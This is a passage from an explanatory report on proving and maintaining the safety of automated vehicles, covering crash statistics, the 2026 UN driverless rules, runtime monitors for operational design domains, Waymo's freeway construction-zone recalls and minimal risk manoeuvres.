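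In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. At the time, US traffic crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. An automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same 100 cars. They concluded that developers could not establish safety by test driving alone.

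Fleets have since become much larger. Waymo passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025. Kusano and colleagues (2025), a team at the company, compared crash rates over its first 56.7 million miles with those of human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

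This is strong evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers on the streets where they worked, though it comes from the company that makes them. It can't show whether they cause fewer deaths. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about 0.6 deaths over the same distance, so even a record with none would prove little. The comparison covers surface streets, so it does not apply to motorways. It also sorts crashes by type and severity instead of weather, and none of the four cities gets much snow. A condition present for 1% of those miles would cover 567,000 miles. Even with no crashes in that condition, the true crash rate could be as high as one per 189,000 miles.

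Operators can look at near misses for an earlier signal. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that catalogues vehicle regulations, summarises a European Commission study of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a dataset of human driving. The Commission tested how well simple measures distinguished crashes from normal driving. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, so a random crash ranked as riskier than a random sample of normal driving 88% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

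An operator could use such measures to compare rainy trips with dry ones long before the first crash. But two vehicles are always close together just before a rear-end crash, so part of the result is unsurprising. The warning signs may also be different for an automated vehicle than for a human driver.

### How an average hides a weak condition

Suppose rain fills 5% of a fleet's miles and is ten times as risky as dry weather. If the dry rate is 1 crash per million miles, the average rate is:

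0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

Crashes in rain account for 0.5 of the 1.45, or about 34% of all crashes. If the fleet stayed in the depot when it rained, it would give up 5% of its miles and avoid about a third of its crashes.

The average can still look excellent. The next table uses invented crash rates per million miles. Human drivers also crash more often in rain, but their rate rises by only half.

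| | Dry | Rain | Average with 5% rain | Average with 30% rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated fleet | 1 | 10 | 1.45 | 3.70 |
| Human drivers | 3 | 4.5 | 3.08 | 3.45 |

When 5% of its miles are driven in rain, the automated fleet has 53% fewer crashes than human drivers overall, although it has more than twice as many as they do in the rain. If the company moved the same vehicles to a wetter city, where 30% of miles were driven in rain, they would have 7% more crashes than human drivers. Waymo's recalls also concerned particular situations and were compatible with a good average safety record.

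The weakness is also hard to notice. In its first million miles, the fleet would drive 50,000 in rain and average half a crash there, so the chance of seeing none is 61%. To show that it was at least as safe as human drivers in rain, it would need about 667,000 rainy miles without a crash. Because only 5% of its miles are rainy, it would have to drive about 13 million miles in total. If test drivers went out only when it rained, they would need to drive only 667,000.

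A maker should therefore report the average together with the miles, events and upper limit for each important condition. If the upper limit for a condition is too high, the maker can collect more evidence under that condition or remove it from the ODD.

### The UN rules of 2026

Regulators now require makers to assemble this evidence into a single argument. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One, Global Technical Regulation 26, falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where makers certify their own vehicles. The other, UN Regulation 185, falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's approvals. Its adopted text is document ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137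 with the amendments in WP.29-199-07, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles, so a maker could use it to seek approval for the depot truck.

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the main duties in the January draft of the global regulation. The maker must describe the ODD, including its geographic limits, roads, speed limits, weather, light and other road users. The maker must also run a safety management system, a process for controlling risk from development until after launch, and have it audited internally and externally. It must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and show that its simulation tools are credible. The vehicle must record safety-related data in a standard format.

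The safety case combines these parts into one argument. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) works through one branch of such a case for automated trucks that drive between hubs. The top claim is that a truck does not cause unreasonable risk when it leaves its ODD. The claims below it are that the truck monitors the ODD and that it carries out a minimal risk manoeuvre once it classifies an event as an exit. Each claim needs evidence, which for the depot truck could include a calibration record for the rain sensor and track tests in which engineers trigger a false rain reading and check that the truck responds. The argument includes the ODD as context, so anyone who changes a limit also has to recheck the claims that depend on it.

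After launch, the maker must monitor its vehicles, investigate safety-relevant occurrences, including operation outside the ODD, and report them to the authorities. Working groups have been drafting guidance on how to interpret these rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises two proposals. The first would describe operation outside the ODD as a "failure to meet the ODD conditions" instead of a "violation". Under the second, the maker would have to report poor performance inside the declared ODD if it went beyond expected variation or came from an event that presented an unreasonable risk.

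How the maker writes the ODD therefore affects what the maker reports. If the depot truck skids in rain of 9 millimetres an hour, above its limit of 7.5, the maker should report operation outside the ODD. A skid at 6 millimetres an hour would cast doubt on whether the truck can handle the conditions the maker declared it could. If the specification said only "light rain", the maker and the authority could disagree about whether the truck had been outside its ODD.

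Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected it to take effect about a month after the vote, but the official notice from the United Nations (2026) gives the agreement's members six months from 30 July to object, and the regulation will fail only if more than a fifth of them do. Countries in the 1998 agreement start their own national processes and can decline to adopt the global regulation if they give their reasons in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own law, but expects it to influence American regulators.

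### What the assessor has to decide

The rules contain few numbers. One requirement in the January draft is that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements. According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass and fail criteria.

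A valet-parking system and a motorway truck have so little in common that a fixed set of tests would suit neither, and makers could tune their systems to pass a published test. Without fixed tests, however, two competent authorities may read the same safety case and reach different decisions. Under the 1958 agreement, an approval from the more lenient authority can be valid in the territory of the stricter one.

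UN News reports that a system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. The invented fleet in the table above meets that standard on average but fails it in rain. An assessor who accepts the average will approve the fleet for all weather, while one who applies the standard to each condition will require the maker to improve the system or exclude rain from the domain.

The assessor also chooses which tests to repeat. Under a European Commission proposal from April 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), this choice would depend on the feature, its ODD and the scenarios in the safety case, and the assessor could use simulation within the tool's proven scope. Repeating only the maker's own scenarios will probably produce the same results, but an assessor who suspects a gap can investigate it by choosing different tests, such as one that combines strong gusts, an empty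 trailer and a wet road.

Other parts of the rules are unfinished. GlobalAutoRegs lists a British paper from September 2026 that found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. Japan has raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision. Assessors can see little of how such a model reaches a decision, and may struggle to reproduce its behaviour or trace the cause of a crash. Passing a test is therefore weaker evidence that the system would pass in slightly different conditions, so assessors may need to test more closely spaced conditions.

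The guidance document should narrow some of these differences, but the UN forum will not vote on it before March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs also summarises one proposal for the document's introduction, which would state that its examples are neither exhaustive nor compulsory and that assessors must judge each safety case on its own merits. The motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) similarly describes the rules themselves as the beginning of an evolving framework and warns against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

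China's delegate told the UN working party that the Chinese regulation builds on the global draft with more specific provisions. The resulting mandatory standard covers Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles and applies to new types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. More specific provisions should make decisions more consistent, but a system can meet all of them and still perform poorly in conditions they don't cover.

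## Detecting that conditions have left the domain

The evidence in a safety case applies to the depot truck only while the truck is inside its ODD. Because no one is in the cab, the truck has to detect when rain, wind or road works have taken it outside the ODD. It does this with a runtime monitor, a component that checks while the truck is running whether the conditions for safe operation still hold. Engineers can build one in several ways, and each misses different things.

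### Checking measurements against limits

The simplest monitor compares each measurement with its limit in the specification. If the rain sensor reads 8 millimetres an hour and the limit is 7.5, the truck is outside its ODD. Dario and colleagues point out that most monitors of this kind apply fixed rules, so engineers can verify and certify them.

A sensor that can read 10% low may show 6.75 when rain reaches the limit of 7.5 millimetres an hour, so the alarm has to go off at 6.75. Rain that hovers around the limit would make the truck leave and re-enter its ODD every few minutes. Engineers can prevent this by setting a stricter condition for resuming, such as ten minutes below 5 millimetres an hour. A rain sensor covered in ice may report no rain, so the monitor should treat an implausible or missing reading as a possible exit from the ODD.

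Some accurate readings come too late. The infrared sensor under the truck measures the temperature of the road the truck has already reached, so it cannot detect ice on the bridge ahead. The monitor also checks only the attributes in the specification, so it would not detect a low sun blinding the truck's cameras.

### Comparing sensor data with the training data

Engineers can also monitor whether the sensor data resemble the examples that developers used to train the perception model. Data that don't resemble those examples are called "out of distribution". For instance, a monitor might raise an alarm when a camera image is darker than 99% of the training images. This kind of monitoring doesn't require a list of causes, so it can catch smoke or glare even if nobody wrote them into the ODD.

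However, unfamiliar data are an imperfect sign of failure, because a model may detect a pedestrian in an unusually dark image and miss one in an ordinary image. Engineers can look for failures more directly by examining the model's internal values or its output, which Dario and colleagues call "out-of-model-scope" monitoring. For example, if a pedestrian disappears from one frame and reappears in the next, the detection is probably faulty. But this monitoring depends on the model it is checking, so there may be no sign of trouble if the model never detects the pedestrian.

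### A test on runway images

In April 2026, Dario and colleagues compared these methods on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained the model on 6,410 computer-generated images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. It made a mistake in 20.2% of the test images. They then added three monitors:

- The ODD monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with fixed limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the runway. It did not check the weather, because the dataset had no weather records.
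- The out-of-distribution monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, visual complexity and number of edges, and rejected images with extreme values.
- The out-of-model-scope monitor stored the model's internal values for correct detections, grouped them, and drew a boundary around each group. It rejected detections whose values fell outside every boundary.

Their published scores give these percentages:

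| Monitor | Images rejected | Share of the model's errors caught | Error rate in the accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 21% | 23% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 19% | 20% | 19.9% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 11% | 20% | 18.1% |
| All three | 41% | 48% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors. On these ordinary images, the ODD and out-of-distribution monitors caught barely more than that, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught nearly twice as many. This result counts less against the ODD monitor, which is meant to enforce the limits whether or not the model works beyond them. But it suggests that the model did not begin to fail at the position limits.

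Dario and colleagues emphasise that the monitors complement one another. Together, the monitors caught far more errors than any one alone, but they also rejected 31% of all the images even though the model had got them right. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system with so many interruptions is not ready for safety-critical use.

They then degraded the same test images with brightness, fog, noise and two kinds of blur, each at three strengths. The ODD monitor could not have detected these changes because the aircraft's position stayed the same. The out-of-distribution monitor rejected 95% of images with heavy fog, but only 19% of those with medium "frosted" blur, which looks like a view through frosted glass. It rejected the same share of clean images, although the blur had almost doubled the model's error rate to 39%. With the heaviest noise, the model was wrong 82% of the time, and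 the out-of-model-scope monitor caught only 6% of its errors. A truck whose camera lenses can ice over would therefore need a separate check for ice.

### Recognising conditions with vision-language models

The depot truck's ODD excludes road works that nobody has surveyed that day, so the truck has to be able to recognise road works. Training a detector for every such condition would take a great deal of work. In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (May 2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues tested the alternative of using vision-language models without training them for the task. These are general-purpose AI models that can answer questions about images.

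The team, which includes researchers from Volkswagen, collected ten images of each of 232 conditions, including road markings, signs, scenery and weather. They measured recall, the share of images in which the model named the right condition. When they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a plain list of all the conditions, its recall was 0.40. Splitting the list among five prompts, each addressed to an "expert" in one category, raised recall to 0.59, and adding definitions and step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.73. Asking the model to check its own answers lowered recall to 0.36. Asking it to start by identifying the type of road lowered recall to 0.22, because a mistake about the road ruled out the right answer later.

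With the best prompts, the four models scored as follows:

| Model | All conditions | Weather only |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 |

The model with the best overall score ranked only third for weather, so an engineer who chose a rain detector by overall score would have missed the best model for weather.

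Another test used street scenes with fewer, more common categories, and also counted false detections. Gemini found 97.7% of the labelled objects and GPT-4o found 92.2%, but 29% of Gemini's detections were wrong, compared with 18% of GPT-4o's. Ünal and colleagues prefer GPT-4o for this task because a false detection can make a vehicle stop unnecessarily in dense traffic.

They consider a recall of 0.73 too low for a vehicle to rely on by itself, but useful for checking a route in advance, when a person can review the results. Their images mostly showed each condition clearly and in daylight, so the models would probably do worse on a wet night. A moving truck's cameras would capture each condition more than once, but a model that fails to recognise an unusual sign in one frame will often fail in the next. If each image instead had an independent 27% chance of a miss, a model would miss the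 same condition in five images only 0.14% of the time. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may score higher. The best prompts also needed about 24,000 tokens of text for each image, and the vehicle would have to submit the image five times, which could be too slow and expensive while driving.

### Weather reports and closure notices

Outside information, such as the weather radar a dispatcher checks before a trip, can reveal conditions beyond the range of the truck's sensors. A highway authority's data feed can list a lane closure the day before, so the truck can avoid that road.

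The people and systems that supply this information can get it wrong or fail to send it. A crew may start work two hours early, put the cones 500 metres from the planned place, or finish without cancelling the notice. Police who stop traffic after a crash give no advance notice. A weather station several kilometres away can miss a local cloudburst, and the truck may lose its data connection when the forecast changes. An empty list of closures therefore means only that nobody has reported one, so the truck still needs to look for cones.

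Vehicles can improve the feed by reporting what they find. If one truck meets an unlisted closure, it can warn the others before they reach it. This doesn't help the first truck, and the others get no warning if that truck drives into the closure without recognising it.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor gives mostly false alarms when exits are rare. Suppose a fleet drives 100,000 hours a year and 1 hour in 1,000 contains an ODD exit. The monitor catches 99% of exits and gives a false alarm in 1% of the other hours. In a year it gives 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about 91% of its alarms are false.

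| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hours with an exit | 99 | 1 |
| Hours without an exit | 999 | 98,901 |

Of the monitor's 1,098 alarms, 99 are correct, or about 9%. Catching every exit from the domain would hardly change this share, but cutting false alarms to 0.1% of hours would make about half of the alarms correct.

Keeping false alarms rare is difficult because a monitor may check conditions ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If the checks were independent, limiting false alarms to 1% of hours would require fewer than one false result in 3.6 million checks. The real requirement is less strict because successive camera images are very similar, but the runway monitors still fell far short of it, wrongly rejecting between 7% and 16% of all images.

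When the monitor misses an exit, the vehicle keeps driving in conditions in which nobody has shown it to be safe. A false alarm in a yard may only delay the truck, but on a motorway it can leave a vehicle stationary in front of fast traffic. With these numbers there are ten false alarms for every correct one, so stopping at every alarm makes sense only if a missed exit does more than ten times as much harm as an unnecessary stop. If false alarms are frequent, staff are also tempted to make the monitor less sensitive, which leads to more missed exits.

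A vehicle can reduce the disruption from false alarms by slowing down at the first alarm and stopping only if another check confirms it. If two independent monitors with the same error rates must both raise an alarm before the vehicle stops, they catch 98% of exits from the domain, and about 91% of their joint alarms are correct. Real monitors are seldom independent. For example, spray from a lorry can interfere with a camera and a laser scanner at the same time.

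Outside information also helps, because it shows when an exit is likely. If half the hours in which the closure feed lists road works on the route contain an exit, 99% of the same monitor's alarms in those hours will be right. The truck can therefore react more readily to a possible cone where the feed has listed road works.

### How early the warning must come

A correct alarm is useless if it comes too late. A car on a motorway at 29 metres per second, or about 104 km/h, might take 2 seconds to confirm a closure and begin braking. If it then brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared, the distance it needs is:

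29 × 2 + 29² / (2 × 2) = 58 + 210 = 268 metres

The car therefore has to recognise the closure from at least 270 metres away. At that distance, a cone 70 centimetres tall is about 10 pixels high in the image from a camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view. If the car recognises the closure at 150 metres instead, it will still be travelling at about 78 km/h when it reaches the closure. Braking at 5 metres per second squared would shorten the total distance to 142 metres, but a driver following too closely might hit the car from behind.

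Earlier warnings tend to bring more false alarms, but waiting one more second for a clearer image uses up another 29 metres. The depot truck is slower, so it has slightly more time. At 80 km/h, it needs 168 metres for the same delay and gentle braking, and its ODD requires visibility of at least 200 metres. If an obstacle becomes visible at that distance, the truck has about 1.4 seconds to spare.

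Averaging also delays the alarm. The truck's rain limit applies to a one-minute average, so if rain of 15 millimetres an hour starts suddenly, the average takes 30 seconds to reach 7.5. At the wet-road limit of 60 km/h, the truck travels 500 metres in that time. The maker has to show that the truck can drive those 500 metres safely in the heavier rain.

### Waymo's cars in freeway construction zones

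Waymo began carrying robotaxi passengers on freeways in November 2025, after years of driving on them in California, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company reported that one of its cars in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a construction zone on 11 April 2026, and that five more did the same on 19 April. Crews had planned the closures in advance, but the cars did not recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

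On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that a Waymo also carried a couple through a construction zone at dangerous speed that month while police chased it.

Waymo said that in the May events its cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Its Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall, which the company filed with NHTSA on 17 June. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems, all those capable of driverless freeway driving. Waymo owns the cars, so it could apply the remedy itself as a software update.

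The update began on 16 June and had reached every affected driverless car by 29 June. It made cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might already be in one. It also improved how cars responded to emergency vehicles in these zones. Separately, Waymo changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help a car that had entered one. Cars began to return to freeways on 25 June.

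The problem came back in the autumn, when Waymo recorded eight events involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, according to Wilkins, but three days later three cars entered lanes that a crew had closed with cones. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that this happened on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on another freeway, a Waymo tried to pass police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

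On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The order applies to both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo then paused freeway service everywhere else. It had offered freeway driving in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

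Waymo filed a new recall over the closed lanes on 19 November and said the events had caused no collisions or injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). This recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. On 30 November, Rivers reported that Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

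### Failing to recognise a hazard and giving it too little priority

Waymo's two causes need different remedies. A car that does not recognise a closed lane needs better perception or better outside information. The Phoenix closures were planned, so an accurate closure feed could have warned the cars before they reached the ramp.

A car can also detect every cone and still drive between them, because its planning software gives more weight to something else. Suppose a van drifts towards the car from the left, and cones close the lane on the right. The car could brake and stay in its lane, or swerve into the closed lane, where people may be working. If the software treats the closed lane as free space, the car may swerve, and better detection of cones would not change that. Engineers have to make the software treat entering a closed lane as more dangerous than entering free space. But they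 should not forbid it outright, because swerving into a closed lane that is visibly empty may be better than a high-speed crash.

Waymo did not report how many of the seven Bay Area cars had each problem, so outsiders cannot tell how much improving detection would have helped. The company's engineers can check each car's log to see whether perception failed, which it did if the cones are missing from the list of detected objects. Otherwise, they should look at how the software chose the path. The flooded-road recall also involved a failure after detection. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that a car could detect the water and slow down without stopping.

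A car can also recognise something and then lose track of it. On 19 November Waymo filed another recall, over how its cars respond to people directing traffic at intersections. According to Claims Journal, the recall came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. A monitor could fail in the same way at road works if it treated the closure as over whenever a lorry hid the cones. It should wait for positive evidence that the lane has reopened, such as a clear view of normal traffic in it.

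Waymo reported 13 events in April and May and 11 in October and November, so the June update did not solve the problem. The update may still have reduced the rate of events, but checking this would require knowing how many closures the cars passed in each period.

Waymo must give the DMV enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to California's freeways, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). The company can collect some of this evidence now, because it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. If the cars passed 3,000 varied closures without trying to enter one, Waymo could be 95% confident that they would enter fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar closures. Few of those closures would include a van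 drifting into the car's lane, so Waymo would have to test that combination separately, in simulation and on a track.

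## Stopping or continuing safely after leaving the domain

Suppose the depot truck is on the dual carriageway when its monitor confirms an ODD exit or a failed component. The cab is empty, so the automated system must either drive on for a while or stop at once. The right choice depends on what still works, where the truck is and how soon help can arrive.

### Four responses, in order of preference

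| Response | When it is suitable | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the trip under tighter limits | The truck can handle all of the remaining route in its present state | Perception, positioning, computing, steering, brakes and power, with enough backup to stop if something else fails |
| Leave at the next exit | The truck can drive safely for a few more minutes, but not for the whole route | The same equipment for a shorter time, including a clear view of the exit lane |
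| Stop on the shoulder | The exit is too far away, and the shoulder is wide and empty | Steering, brakes, power, and a view of the shoulder and any lane the truck must cross |
| Stop in the lane | The truck can no longer leave its lane safely | Brakes, hazard lights and enough steering to stay in the lane |

If one of its two power supplies fails, the truck still drives normally, but a second failure could leave it without steering, so it should take the next exit. If rain exceeds the limit, all the equipment still works, but the truck should drive to the exit only if the maker has shown that it can handle heavier rain at a lower speed. If the steering is failing, the truck should pull onto the shoulder only if it can still do so under control.

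The truck's ODD covers only the mapped route and the two yards, so before the truck can leave at an exit, the maker has to survey that exit and a place to park beyond it.

How long the truck would stand still also matters. Suppose a truck stopped in a live lane has a 1 in 2,000 chance of a crash each minute. If recovery takes 30 minutes, the total risk is about 1.5%. If the truck instead limps to an exit for three minutes, with a 1 in 500 chance of a crash each minute, the total is 0.6%. Limping is four times as dangerous per minute but safer overall, unless someone can clear the lane within 12 minutes. Shanghai's rules for driverless test and demonstration vehicles require operators to send staff to an immobilised vehicle within 15 minutes, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026).

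Moving a damaged vehicle can also make things worse. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, warn that it might swerve into a faster lane and stop there, or set off when other drivers expect it to stay put. They list nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including flash ice, power failures and passengers who interfere with the controls. In brainstorming sessions with up to eight participants, they used a series of yes-or-no questions to trace what could happen in five of these situations. In most cases the vehicle could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design. The sessions did not estimate how likely these outcomes are.

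### What the vehicle needs after a fault

The truck needs about 6 seconds and 62 metres to stop in its lane from 80 km/h, braking at 4 metres per second squared. Stopping on the shoulder might take 5 seconds to change lanes and another 11 to brake at 2 metres per second squared, or about 235 metres in total. The truck's sensors, steering and power have to keep working throughout. Driving to an exit can take several minutes.

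A truck's maker has to decide what the truck will do after each fault before choosing its backup equipment. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) makes this decision part of the vehicle's design. For each fault, the engineer decides whether the vehicle will drive normally, drive in a degraded mode or perform only a minimal risk manoeuvre, then works out which capabilities it must retain.

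Their method scores each capability by its weakest layer, relative to the undamaged vehicle:

retained capability = min(sensing, computing, network, power, steering and braking)

If a fault leaves steering and braking at 0.4 and everything else at 0.9 or more, the result is 0.4. If driving to the exit requires 0.7 and stopping in the lane requires 0.3, the truck can only stop in the lane.

A separate check covers each direction around the vehicle, because a truck that loses the sensor watching the lane beside its trailer may keep most of its sensing but still be unable to change lanes safely.

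Ferreira and Fallahi tried the method on an invented vehicle. Removing components could save little. Moving or combining them saved more, and the best design cut lifetime cost by 5.55%. That figure depends on made-up prices, but under the method a lower cost can never make up for a missing safety capability.

### Where a stop is dangerous

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a minimal risk condition, which can still be dangerous, from a safe state, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

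The fast lane of a motorway is the clearest example. A driver at 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 124 metres to stop. If the vehicle in front hides a stopped truck and swerves aside when the truck is 60 metres from the driver, the driver will hit the truck at about 100 km/h.

In an earlier study, some members of Brettin's team concluded that braking can be unsafe even on slower roads. They simulated a remotely driven vehicle that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line, and varied how hard it braked and how quickly the driver behind reacted.

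From 60 km/h, the depot truck stops in 69 metres if it brakes at 2 metres per second squared and in 35 metres at 4. If it starts braking 50 metres before a level crossing, the gentler rate would leave the front of the 16.5-metre truck 19 metres past the near edge of the crossing, with its trailer on the rails. The harder rate would stop it in time. If the fault appears 20 metres before the rails, the truck has to drive across and stop on the other side.

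Stopping in a tunnel can be dangerous because there may be no shoulder and smoke from a fire can fill the tunnel. Satellite positioning fails there, and the radio link may fail too, so remote staff might not see what has happened. At 50 km/h, a vehicle needs only 36 seconds to drive through a 500-metre tunnel. It should check its equipment before the entrance and, if a fault appears inside, keep going to the far end if it can.

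On a flooded road, the vehicle should stop before it reaches the water, on ground that won't flood soon. If the water is rising, the vehicle may also have to reverse or turn round.

A stopped vehicle can endanger people without hitting them. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, that stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered it away. It also describes several automated vehicles that pulled over as a precaution during severe weather in Austin in 2024 but partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. The paper draws these cases from news reports and public records, so they cannot show how often stops cause such problems.

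One robotaxi dragged a pedestrian underneath it after a human driver had hit the person. A vehicle that has just been in a collision should therefore stay where it is until it has confirmed that nobody is underneath, even if the shoulder would normally be a better place to stop.

The maker can mark crossings, tunnels and fire station exits on the map as places where the vehicle should avoid stopping. That won't help on a long bridge without a shoulder. If the only available stop on a road would be unacceptable, Kröger and Brettin suggest that the maker consider excluding the road from the ODD, even if the vehicle can drive on it.

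### A warehouse vehicle and a motorway truck

A warehouse vehicle can usually stop where it is, because the vehicle behind it is slow enough to stop within a few metres. The designer can therefore use brakes that engage automatically when the power fails, which hold the vehicle in place without sensors or a computer. The site manager mainly has to keep vehicles from stopping in fire doorways and escape routes.

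A loaded truck on a motorway can't safely respond to a power failure by locking its brakes, because it would stop in front of traffic that needs more than 100 metres to avoid it. It needs backup power, steering and sensing to reach a safer place. Car parks allow a simpler response because vehicles move slowly. Under the European Commission's valet-parking rules, a driver can switch a stopped car to manual mode and drive it away.

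### A smaller domain for a damaged vehicle

A truck with one failed sensor can no longer handle its whole ODD, but it may still handle part of it. In 2018, Colwell and colleagues at the University of Waterloo in Canada proposed that the vehicle work out that part while driving. This part is its restricted operational domain, the conditions it can handle with the equipment that still works. Colwell's *Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain* describes a system that keeps a digital version of the ODD and changes it as the vehicle's capabilities change.

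A vehicle that has lost some of its capabilities may be able to handle only part of its full ODD. If the current conditions are within that part, the vehicle can continue under the tighter limits. If they are outside that part but still within the full ODD, the vehicle has to change its conditions, for example by slowing down, or carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

Suppose the depot truck loses its long-range forward sensor, and the remaining sensors can reliably detect obstacles only up to 80 metres ahead. With the same 2-second delay and gentle braking used earlier to calculate warning distances, its speed *v* in metres per second must satisfy:

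2*v* + *v*²/(2 × 2) ≤ 80

The highest speed that satisfies this is 14.3 metres per second, or about 52 km/h, so the maker sets the limit at 50. The other new limits below are also invented:

| Attribute | Full ODD | Without the long-range sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's speed | 80 km/h, or 60 km/h on a wet road | 50 km/h |
| Rain | Up to 7.5 mm an hour | Up to 2.5 mm an hour, because rain shortens the remaining sensors' range |
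| Dual carriageway | The whole mapped stretch | Only as far as the next exit |

At 50 km/h, the truck would be too slow to stay on the dual carriageway for long. A car travelling at 110 km/h would close on it at 60 km/h, twice as fast as if the truck were travelling at 80 km/h.

The truck's response to the same fault then depends on the road and the weather. On the ordinary road near the depot, in dry weather, it finishes its trip at 50 km/h. On the dual carriageway, it leaves at the next exit. If rain is falling at 4 millimetres an hour, the truck is outside its restricted domain and should stop on the shoulder if it can.

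The truck also has to operate safely during the change. If it is travelling at 80 km/h on a dry road when the sensor fails, it needs about 4 seconds of gentle braking to slow to 50 km/h. If an obstacle appears 80 metres ahead during that time, the truck has to react within half a second and brake at 4 metres per second squared, which would stop it in 73 metres if it were still travelling at 80 km/h.

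Colwell built the system on the university's research vehicle as a proof of concept. Using it on a commercial truck would take far more evidence, because the maker would have to find the right limits for each fault and test the truck within them. If 12 components can each fail, there are 12 possible single faults and 66 possible pairs of faults. The approach also depends on the truck detecting the fault, which is difficult if, for example, ice gradually covers a lens.

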